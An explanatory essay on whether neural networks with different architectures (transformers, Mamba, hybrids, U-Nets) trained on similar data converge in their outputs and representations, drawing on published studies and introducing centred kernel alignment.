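# Do different neural network architectures trained on similar data become the same model?

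## What is claimed to converge, and what training fixes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples and changes the weights bit by bit until the outputs fit the examples better. Image classifiers, translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are all trained this way.

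Networks with different designs often behave similarly after training on the same or overlapping data, and sometimes their internal activity is similar too. Researchers call this convergence. Some people draw the stronger conclusion that the dataset, not the network's design, determines what a model is. If they are right, two companies that train on much the same text will sell models with much the same faults, and a customer who checks one model's answers against the other's will catch fewer errors than expected.

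### Training, step by step

To train a language model, software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's weights start as random numbers, so at first its output is noise. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program then computes a loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch of text, for trillions of tokens.

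Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, write the goal of the procedure in one line:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\in D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(f_\theta(z)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the training data, made up of inputs $z$ and right answers $y$ (for a language model, the text so far and the next token). The weights are $\theta$, and the loss is $\mathcal{L}$. The main body of the network, $f$, turns an input into a list of numbers, and a small final part, the head $h$, turns that list into an answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the data as small as possible.

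The formula includes several of the things that can differ between two models. $D$ is the corpus, the text or images used for training. The architecture is the design of $f$ and $h$, meaning how the layers are built and connected. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token can draw directly on every earlier token, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Size is the number of weights in $\theta$. The objective consists of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and what counts as a right answer, and it can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, Li and colleagues made pictures that each contain a coloured shape and a digit, so that the same pictures can train one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.

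The formula is also written as if training found the single best setting of the weights, which no real run does. A great many settings give almost the same loss, and which one a run ends on depends partly on the optimiser (the rule that turns each loss into a change of the weights) and on the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data). Li and colleagues therefore repeated each of their image experiments with ten seeds.

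The formula also leaves out post-training, because it describes one stage of training and a modern assistant goes through several. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose data, code and intermediate versions are public. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Pretraining, the long first stage on a broad corpus, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with extra mathematics and code, and then a stage on long documents. The team then turned the base models into assistants by training them to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and then, by reinforcement learning, to produce answers that earn a reward.

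According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. But a stage's token count is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct start from the same base model, yet Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Instruct replies directly. The stages also overlap, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining.

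Models trained on "the same data" may share only a data mixture, which is the list of sources in a corpus and the proportion of each. The mixture for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has seven parts: filtered web pages, academic papers, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedic text, and general code. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens of this mixture, the 13-billion model on 5 trillion, and the 32-billion model on 6 trillion, so the two larger models saw some of the text more than once.

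### Outputs and representations

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes partway to its output, such as the value of $f$ in the formula. Li and colleagues use "functional similarity" for agreement between two networks' outputs and "representational similarity" for agreement between their representations.

Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, where each switch is either off (0) or on (1). Networks A and B have the same architecture, with two internal units that each output 1 when a weighted sum of the switches passes a threshold, and a final step that combines the units' outputs. In A, one unit detects whether at least one switch is on, the other detects whether both are on, and the final step subtracts the second output from the first. In B, one unit detects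 whether only the left switch is on, the other detects whether only the right switch is on, and the final step adds the two outputs.

| Left, right | Inside A | Inside B | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

A and B give the same answers in all four cases, so no test made of those cases can tell them apart. Their internal lists differ, and relabelling the units would not make them match, because A has the same list for "left only" and "right only" while B has two different ones. The models' answers differ on an input outside the four cases, with both switches set halfway, at 0.5. The switches then sum to 1, which is enough for A's "at least one" unit (threshold 0.5) but not for its "both" unit (threshold 1.5), so A answers 1. B's units depend on the difference between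 the switches, which is zero, so B answers 0. Two models that have agreed on every test so far may therefore disagree on a new kind of input, and differences in their internals can give some warning of this.

The reverse also happens. Attach two different heads to one body, and the result is two networks with identical representations and different answers.

The loss depends only on a network's outputs. For next-token prediction, the average loss is lowest only when the output probabilities match the true frequencies with which each token follows each stretch of text. Any two networks that reached this minimum would therefore give the same outputs, whatever their architecture, but their internals could still differ (A and B both do their task perfectly). No real network reaches the minimum. Most long passages occur only once in a corpus, if at all, so the corpus alone does not determine the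 right probabilities for new text. The network has to generalise to such text, and architecture, optimiser and seed can all affect how it does so.

### Three claims

"Models converge" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that models trained on the same data give the same outputs. James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, made a well-known version of it in a 2023 blog post. "The same outputs" could mean the same scores or the same answers. Two models that each get 80 per cent of a test right might fail on entirely different questions, so that both are right on only 60 per cent of it.

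A further claim is that such models share internal representations. Networks A and B would be evidence for the claim about outputs and against this one. The claim about representations is harder to test because two networks may have different numbers of internal units. Any comparison has to check whether the inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other.

The boldest claim does not require the training data to be similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different objectives, different data and even different kinds of data (pictures for one, text for the other) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They suggest this happens because all data come from the same world, and larger models with more varied training recover more of its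 structure.

This last claim is in tension with the slogan that the dataset makes the model. If a network trained on pictures and a network trained on text end up with the same representation, the choice of data does not explain how they differ. Both ideas could still be partly right, about different properties of a model. For example, two models could represent the same objects as similar and still produce quite different text. But evidence that models converge regardless of data does not by itself support the claim that data determine a model.

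Li and colleagues also raise the more mundane possibility that models whose training data looks different may have shared much of it.

### Shared sources, undisclosed mixtures

Much of the overlap comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages and gives the archive away. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the collection at more than 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's crawl, and wikipedia.org is among the most frequent domains. The archive leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media, so models trained on it share gaps as well as text.

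Few developers use the raw Common Crawl archive, which is full of advertisements and navigation menus. Most use cleaned selections from it. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists many of these, including C4, mC4, CC100, OSCAR, RealNews and RefinedWeb. Two models' training datasets can therefore have different names but come from the same archive. *Understanding LLMs* (2024) lists both Common Crawl and C4 in the training data for Meta's original LLaMA, along with Wikipedia, GitHub, books, arXiv and Stack Exchange.

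Li and colleagues conclude from the developers' papers that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all trained on subsets of Common Crawl, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM also had Wikipedia and books in common. Jamba mixes transformer layers with Mamba layers, so the overlap in data extends across architectures. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but at least open projects still draw on similar sources. Ettinger and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 pretraining mixture as largely made of the same types of sources as other open recipes. Projects also reuse one another's corpora. For example, the arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 mixture came from an earlier collection called RedPajama.

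Corpora drawn from the same source do not necessarily share the same text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares several public corpora and reports that half of the unique documents in OpenWebText also appear in The Pile, which includes OpenWebText as a source. C4 and the English part of mC4 overlap far less. Both derive from Common Crawl, and mC4 uses a larger portion of it that includes the portion used for C4. The English part of mC4 is only about ten times the size of C4, so if it contained all of C4, C4's documents would make up about a tenth of it. The measured figure is 0.04 per cent. The suggested explanation is that the two projects cleaned and formatted the pages differently, so the same page no longer matches as text. If so, the figure understates how much content the two corpora share, but it also shows how much filtering and cleaning can change the text a network receives.

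Even this comparison is impossible for the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models as of May 2025. Five of the items cover properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, outside access to it, and whether the description would let others replicate it. Eight companies met none of the five. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosure about data, computing power and the other inputs to a model. IBM earned all 34, so companies can disclose this information if they choose to. They have a commercial reason not to, because many treat the selection and composition of their datasets as a trade secret, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*.

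Lawmakers have begun to require developers to disclose information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although some small open-source teams had already produced good ones. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers that August and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, sent formal requests the same month to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires only a "high-level summary" and lets developers give the amount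 of data in general ranges.

When two commercial models give similar answers, an outsider cannot tell how much of the similarity comes from shared training text and how much from similar objectives, architectures or post-training. Separating these causes requires experiments in which researchers choose the training data, or models such as Olmo whose data are public.

The same difficulty arises when a developer replaces one model with the next, often with a new architecture and a corpus that keeps many of the old sources. Which of the old model's skills, biases and other traits, such as its readiness to refuse a request, does the new one inherit? Are these traits passed on mainly through the data mixture, so that differences in data would explain most of the differences in traits between models? If so, they would be heritable in roughly the biological sense.

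## Same data, different architecture: do the outputs match?

James Betker's short post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) claims that, with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". Betker had been at OpenAI for almost a year and had trained many generative models, which produce new images or text. In image generation, he wrote, large convolutional networks produced the same images as transformers, and models that build a picture piece by piece produced the same images as diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. He concluded that the dataset and "nothing else" determines a model's behaviour, so the architecture, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate do not, and that names like ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

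The post contains no measurements. Betker does not name the datasets, say how many models he compared or explain how he judged two images to be the same, and he describes no comparison of text models. His impression is still some evidence, because he has watched so many training runs, but his conclusion goes well beyond what he observed. Engineers only keep training architectures that work, so even if all the ones he tried gave the same results, architecture might matter a good deal outside that group.

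### Why every architecture has the same target

There is a good theoretical reason to expect what Betker saw. Take some stretch of text, and let $p(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is the average of $-\log q(x)$ when $x$ follows the true probabilities. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ splits it into two parts:

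$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log q(x)\right] \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The architecture affects only the divergence, through $q$. All architectures that can represent $p$ therefore have the same lowest loss, and they give the same outputs when they reach it.

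Two models with the same loss are guaranteed to have the same outputs only if that loss is the minimum possible. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "cat" 70 per cent of the time and "dog" 30 per cent of the time. The minimum loss is the entropy, 0.611, which a model reaches by giving "cat" a probability of 0.7. A model that gives "cat" 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives it 0.86 has a loss of 0.695. These losses are almost the same, but the first model rates the two words equally likely, while the second rates "cat" about six times as likely as "dog".

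A similar argument covers diffusion models. During training, a diffusion network (also called a denoiser) receives an image with noise added and has to estimate the clean image. Its squared error is smallest when its estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. That average depends on the data and the amount of noise, and the network's design does not come into it. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, prove that a denoiser close to this ideal must also have learned nearly the right distribution of images:

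$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\le\;\int_0^\infty \frac{\Delta(\sigma)}{\sigma^{3}}\,d\sigma$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of images, $p_\theta$ is the distribution the model generates, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. $\Delta(\sigma)$ is the trained denoiser's mean squared error at that noise level minus the ideal denoiser's. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly. If it adds no randomness along the way, the starting noise and the denoiser determine the picture, so two networks that had both learned the ideal denoiser would turn the same noise into the same picture.

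All this is about a minimum that training never quite reaches, and architecture can affect the result in three ways.

Some architectures lack the capacity to represent $p$, and others could represent it but approach it so slowly that they are still some way off after any realistic amount of computation.

Training also uses only a finite sample from $p$, and a model that has memorised the sample gets the lowest loss on it. Many functions fit the sample, so how a network behaves on new inputs depends on its inductive bias, meaning which of those functions its architecture and optimiser tend to produce.

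Some inputs never occur in the data. The formula multiplies every term by $p(x)$, which is zero for these inputs, so the average loss doesn't depend on what a network does with them. This is why networks A and B gave different outputs when their two switches were set halfway.

Betker's condition that models have enough weights and training time addresses only limited capacity and computing power, not inputs that the data do not cover. With a small dataset, extra weights and time would make different models agree, but only because they would all memorise the data.

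### Image generators, given the same noise

A few months later, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured roughly what Betker had described, in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023). Their main comparison covered seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Most were U-Nets, a convolutional design that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, and one was a transformer. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 samples of starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. A separate network, built to detect copied images, scored the similarity of the two pictures from each sample, and a score above 0.6 counted as a match. Even the least similar pair of models matched on 70 per cent of the samples. Under a cruder criterion, an average difference of less than 15 brightness levels out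 of 255, the lowest figure for any pair was 68 per cent.

"The same images" is therefore roughly right for diffusion models, although about three in ten pictures did not match for the worst pair. It cannot be strictly right for Betker's other example, a model that builds a picture piece by piece, because such a model shares no starting noise with a diffusion model. There he must have meant something looser, such as pictures of the same kind.

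The training objective also affects whether outputs match. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on two older kinds of generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, and found little agreement between models. They took this as a sign that those models fail to capture the distribution of the data. A simpler explanation, which would apply even to perfect models, is that the older objectives reward a generator for producing the right collection of pictures overall but don't specify which noise should produce which picture. Shuffling the noise among the pictures would leave the score unchanged. The diffusion objective fixes that pairing, so the shared dataset is only part of the reason two diffusion models turn the same noise into the same picture.

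Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. With few training images, the models agreed because they all memorised them. The ideal denoiser for a finite set of images has an explicit formula, and the trained networks came very close to it. Agreement was weaker at intermediate sizes and recovered once there were too many images to memorise, when the models also began to produce new pictures. Zhang and colleagues also generated images with one diffusion model and trained a second model on only those images. The two models matched on 80 per cent of noise samples, so the generated images were enough to reproduce most of the first model's pairing of noise with pictures.

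Zhang and colleagues also tested five U-Nets and two transformers on inpainting, a task none of the models had been trained for. In inpainting, the program fills in the missing part of a picture, nudging the image at every step to match the visible part. Agreement stayed strong between models of the same type but dropped notably between U-Nets and transformers. They suggest two possible reasons. The nudge uses the slope of the denoiser (how its output changes when the input changes slightly) as well as its value, and two functions can have almost equal values but quite different slopes. The method may also feed the denoiser images unlike any in its training. If so, the drop is to be expected from the loss formula, because training doesn't constrain a network's output on such images.

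Kadkhodaie and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the data. They trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, with between 1 and 100,000 photographs in each set. With 100 or fewer photographs each, the networks reproduced their own training images, so their outputs differed. With 100,000 each, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which did not resemble any in either training set.

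This result could support Betker, since the outputs come to depend on the distribution rather than the particular sample, but 100,000 photographs are very few for learning a distribution of images. The number of samples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an image has a dimension for every pixel value. Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that the network's inductive bias must make up the difference, and that it happens to suit photographs. To check, they trained networks on artificial images for which the ideal denoiser keeps only a few particular patterns. The networks came close to this ideal but also kept some wave-like patterns that follow the shapes in the image. The training data gave no reason to keep these patterns, and keeping them made the denoising worse. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports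 that convolutional U-Nets favour such patterns and transformers do not appear to. If so, U-Nets and transformers often produce the same pictures despite having different biases, and their outputs should differ mainly where the data do not determine the result.

### Classifiers with equal scores

Researchers have mostly compared image-labelling networks by accuracy, which is a weaker test than comparing individual answers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the common belief that convolutional networks cannot match transformers on very large training sets. They pretrained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, trained them further on ImageNet (a standard benchmark of labelled photographs), and reached 90.4 per cent accuracy. Published figures for comparable vision transformers range from 90.2 to 90.45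 per cent. The best previous NFNet without the extra images had reached 86.8 per cent. That network was also smaller, so the extra images may not account for the whole improvement, but the improvement is many times larger than any difference in accuracy between the architectures.

This is good evidence that neither design has a large advantage, but it is an incomplete test of Betker's claim. The transformer results came from other papers, and those models had trained on an earlier version of the dataset with about 3 billion images. Smith and colleagues also do not report whether the two kinds of network fail on the same photographs. They conclude that data and computing power matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and trains stably. This qualification is fair, but it excludes every architecture for which the conclusion would be false.

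Models with similar average accuracy on a familiar benchmark might also differ on less familiar images. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, kept its accuracy unusually well on new kinds of images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the form of the loss, but found that changing the source of the training images from ImageNet to the YFCC collection substantially changed robustness. They conclude that the training distribution dominates and that other factors play a small role or none. However, they do not list architecture among the explanations they ruled out, so this result only indirectly supports the claim that architecture does not matter.

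### Language models on the same curve

The most direct test for text is Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They plotted each model as a point, with its loss on one body of text along one axis and its loss on another text or a test along the other. As a model trains, its point moves along a curve towards the corner where both losses are low. The curve fits the form

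$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the two losses, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest values each can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants estimated from the points. The curve describes how progress on one kind of text carries over to another. If models with a new architecture land on the old curve, the change has not affected how the model generalises, even if it has affected how fast the model gets there.

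They trained Llama models (transformers) and Mamba models (state-space models) on three corpora, added public models, and collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Changing the corpus moved the curve a long way. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved it slightly. Changing from Llama to Mamba barely moved it, and neither did changes to the size of the model, the length of text it sees at once or the optimiser settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared pairs of models directly, each with about 420 million weights and about 8 billion tokens of training:

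| Training corpus | Loss on unseen text from that corpus (same for both) | Average test loss, Mamba | Average test loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Average test loss depends more on the data than on the architecture. Switching the architecture changes it by 0.02 to 0.16, while switching the corpus changes it by as much as 0.87.

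Some individual results differ more than the averages do. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have losses of 5.27 (Mamba) and 5.73 (Llama), although they predict unseen text from their own corpus equally well. The models are also weak (Mamba never beat chance accuracy on the harder version of that test), and a comparison cannot reveal a difference in an ability that neither model has yet. The largest concern is that the tests are mainly short questions on common sense and general knowledge, and none requires a model to find and repeat an exact detail from a long text.

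### Where a fixed-size memory shows

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models of similar size, both trained on The Pile. The Mamba models predicted text from The Pile better, but Pythia was far better at looking up a phone number in a list of names and numbers given in the prompt. This is a counterexample to what Mayilvahanan and colleagues inferred a year later, that two models trained on the same data with similar training losses will do about equally well on tests.

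The difference has to do with what each architecture keeps of the earlier text. A state-space model can use only what its fixed-size state holds about the text so far. If two different texts leave the model in the same state, it must continue both the same way, so it cannot repeat both correctly.

Jelassi and colleagues turn this into a limit by counting. With an alphabet of $D$ symbols there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$. A model with $|S|$ possible states can copy at most $|S|$ of them correctly. If all strings are equally likely, its error rate is therefore at least

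$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

A model with a 10-bit state has only 1,024 possible states, but there are 17,576 possible three-letter strings. It can therefore copy at most 1,024 of those strings, or about 6 per cent, no matter how well it trains. To copy longer strings, it needs a state that grows in proportion to their length.

A transformer avoids the limit because it keeps a record of every earlier token, so the record grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues show how a transformer with only two layers can copy. The transformer takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original, and outputs the token that came next there. This method fails only when the sequence occurs more than once in the original, which is unlikely for longer sequences. Keeping the record takes a lot of memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that for a text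 of 32,000 tokens, a layer with full attention (the transformer's mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens) stores 512 mebibytes, while a layer of their recurrent design, which also has a fixed-size state, stores about one.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested much larger models in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model (a faster successor), each with about 8 billion weights, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same settings. On five common tests of language understanding, the average scores were almost identical, at 67.9 per cent for the transformer, 68.1 for Mamba and 68.6 for Mamba-2. On the phone book task, the transformer was almost always right for lists up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it had seen in training, while both Mamba models began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens. Their wrong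 answers usually had several digits of the correct number in the right places, so the models had retained the list, but inexactly. Their accuracy improved when the prompt named the person before the list, since they then had the name while processing the entries, but it still fell as the list grew.

The counting argument does not explain why the errors start so early. By the dimensions that Waleffe and colleagues list, the state of their Mamba-2 model contains about 59 million numbers (8,192 × 128 in each of 56 layers), in principle enough to store millions of tokens. The model apparently does not learn to use that space for exact storage. Jelassi and colleagues had anticipated this, and they trained small models only to copy strings to see how hard copying is to learn. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. After training on strings of up to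 50 symbols, the transformers' accuracy declined gradually on longer strings, while that of the fixed-state models fell to zero almost at once. *Retrievit* (2026) similarly reports that a larger state helps Mamba models on a retrieval task, but that they still do worse than an ordinary transformer. So the early errors seem to occur because the architecture does not easily learn exact storage, and the hard limit on the state's capacity would matter only for far longer texts.

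Waleffe and colleagues also found that the gap between architectures on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, depended on how the answers were scored. In the usual format, the model must answer with the letter A, B, C or D, and guessing gives 25 per cent. With five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3 per cent and the two Mamba models 28.0 and 29.2. When the researchers dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers, the scores were 39.2, 39.3 and 38.2 per cent. The three models had therefore learned about the same amount, but the Mamba models lacked the ability to link an answer to its letter. More training mostly fixed this: after 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was only 1.4 points behind the transformer on the standard format. The phone book errors remained, so Betker's condition of enough training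 time mostly removes the difference on the exam format but not, at this scale, the difference in exact recall.

### Hybrids and what average loss hides

Adding a few attention layers to a recurrent model restores exact recall, as expected if attention provides it. Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 56 layers. Trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens as a transformer, the hybrid beat it on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. A version extended for longer texts made no mistakes when looking up numbers in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens.

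*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 models trained on one corpus, FineWeb-Edu. The ratio of recurrent layers to full-attention layers runs from 24:1 to 3:1, and the study also includes ordinary transformers and models with no full attention. General language modelling performance stayed about the same across the ratios, but recall improved as the share of full attention rose. Because the corpus was fixed, the differences in recall came from the architecture alone.

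Recurrent layers are, in principle, better than transformers at keeping track of things that change. If a program sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 1, 2 and 3 and then swaps $a$ and $c$, a recurrent layer can update its record at each step. A transformer must work through the whole sequence of changes in a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory there are tracking problems it cannot solve in general.

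Merrill and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice by training a close counterpart to Olmo 3, the open transformer with 7 billion weights. Three quarters of the layers in their model, Olmo Hybrid, are Gated DeltaNet layers, a recent recurrent design, where Olmo 3 uses attention restricted to the latest 4,096 tokens. The hybrid reached the same loss on Common Crawl text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same MMLU accuracy with 49 per cent fewer. This fits with the finding that architecture barely moves the loss-to-loss curve, because two models can follow the same curve at different speeds. For a developer with a fixed budget, though, the model that learns faster will be better by the end of training.

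Data added later in training affected mathematics and code scores much more than architecture did. After pretraining, the hybrid was ahead of the transformer in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and behind in code (17.1 against 19.6). Midtraining raised the hybrid to 61.2 in mathematics and 32.9 in code, and the transformer to 59.8 and 32.1. Both models gained more than 34 points in mathematics and finished 1.4 points apart. The comparison is imperfect because their midtraining mixtures and some settings differed slightly. A clear difference remained on RULER, a set of tasks that involve finding and combining details in a long text. After the researchers adapted both models to long texts by the same method, the transformer did better at 4,000 tokens (95.8 against 92.8) and the hybrid did better at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9).

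In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) then asked which tokens account for the difference in loss between these two models. On average, the hybrid's loss is only 0.038 lower on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words, such as "the" and "of". A gap of 0.038 means that the hybrid gives the right word a probability about 4 per cent higher. The advantage almost disappears where the text repeats an earlier passage, since the transformer can look up the continuation. Li and Merrill also point out that no architecture can gain much where few tokens could come next. Once the kind of token is known, the best predictor's divergence from the truth is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 1.1 for three kinds of closing bracket and 9.2 for 10,000 nouns.

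Two models can differ little on average and still give different answers. In one artificial test, a prompt gives two people or things different attributes, continues with up to about a thousand tokens of filler, and then asks which of them has a certain attribute. The hybrid did better than chance at every filler length, while the transformer did worse than chance at middle lengths. When the task was to close a bracket opened earlier, the transformer did better than the hybrid at every distance.

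The strongest evidence against judging by average loss comes from a smaller set of models, with about a billion weights each, trained on matched data. Late in training, a transformer and a purely recurrent model had roughly the same average loss. Li and Merrill divided the tokens into groups and found that the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the transformer's on tokens that complete a repeated sequence of five, so it gave the right token a probability 10 to 18 per cent lower. Its loss was lower than the transformer's on content words that did not repeat earlier text, and the two differences cancelled out in the average.

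### Which outputs converge

Betker was nearly right about diffusion models used in the ordinary way. If the dataset is large, different architectures usually turn the same noise into the same picture, though they don't do so reliably on tasks outside their training. Language models with different architectures converge in their knowledge, their scores on short tests, and how progress on one text carries over to another. They still differ in exact recall from the prompt, tracking of changing facts, and speed of learning. All the matched language models here have fewer than 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so these gaps could grow or shrink with scale.

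None of these studies of language models measures how often two architectures give the same answer to the same question or make the same mistake. That agreement matters most to someone checking one model against another, and comparisons of this kind have left it largely untested. For inheritance, the results suggest that if a developer kept the corpus but replaced every attention layer with a fixed-size state, the new model would have about as much knowledge as the old one but could no longer reliably quote a long document in its input.

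## How the similarity of two networks is measured

Networks that give the same outputs may compute them differently, as networks A and B did. To check whether they do, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and compares their representations. Comparing these entry by entry doesn't work, because one network may have 768 units in a layer and the other 4,096. Even if the widths are equal, unit 5 in one network has no particular connection with unit 5 in the other, because swapping two units along with their weights reorders the entries without changing the outputs.

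A layer's whole coordinate system is arbitrary, not just the order of its units. Suppose a layer's activity $X$ is multiplied by the next layer's weights $W$. Replacing $X$ by $XM$ and $W$ by $M^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the product unchanged. $M$ could rotate the whole space of representations or stretch it in one direction. The same computation can therefore use infinitely many coordinate systems, and the one a training run ends up with depends partly on its random starting weights.

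One way around this is to extract individual features from each network and then match them. The features are extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activity using a few features from a large dictionary. The more common measures instead compare how each network relates the inputs to one another.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that such a measure should ignore rotation and overall scale but not uneven stretching, and so should not ignore every change of the form $XM$. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, an invertible matrix can generally turn its lists into any other set of lists of the same size, so a measure that ignored all these changes would give every such layer the same score. Uneven stretching also matters in practice, since networks trained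 from different seeds tend to vary most along similar directions. The measure should ignore rotation because, if the starting weights favour no direction, training is as likely to produce a rotated version of a representation as the original.

### Centred kernel alignment

The measure they proposed is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Take $n$ inputs and write one network's representations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other's as the rows of $Y$. Subtract from each column its average. The product $XX^\top$ is then an $n \times n$ table of dot products, one for each pair of inputs, and a dot product is large when the two inputs differ from the average in the same direction. The table has the same size however wide the layer is. Linear CKA, the usual version, treats the two tables as long lists and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

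$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

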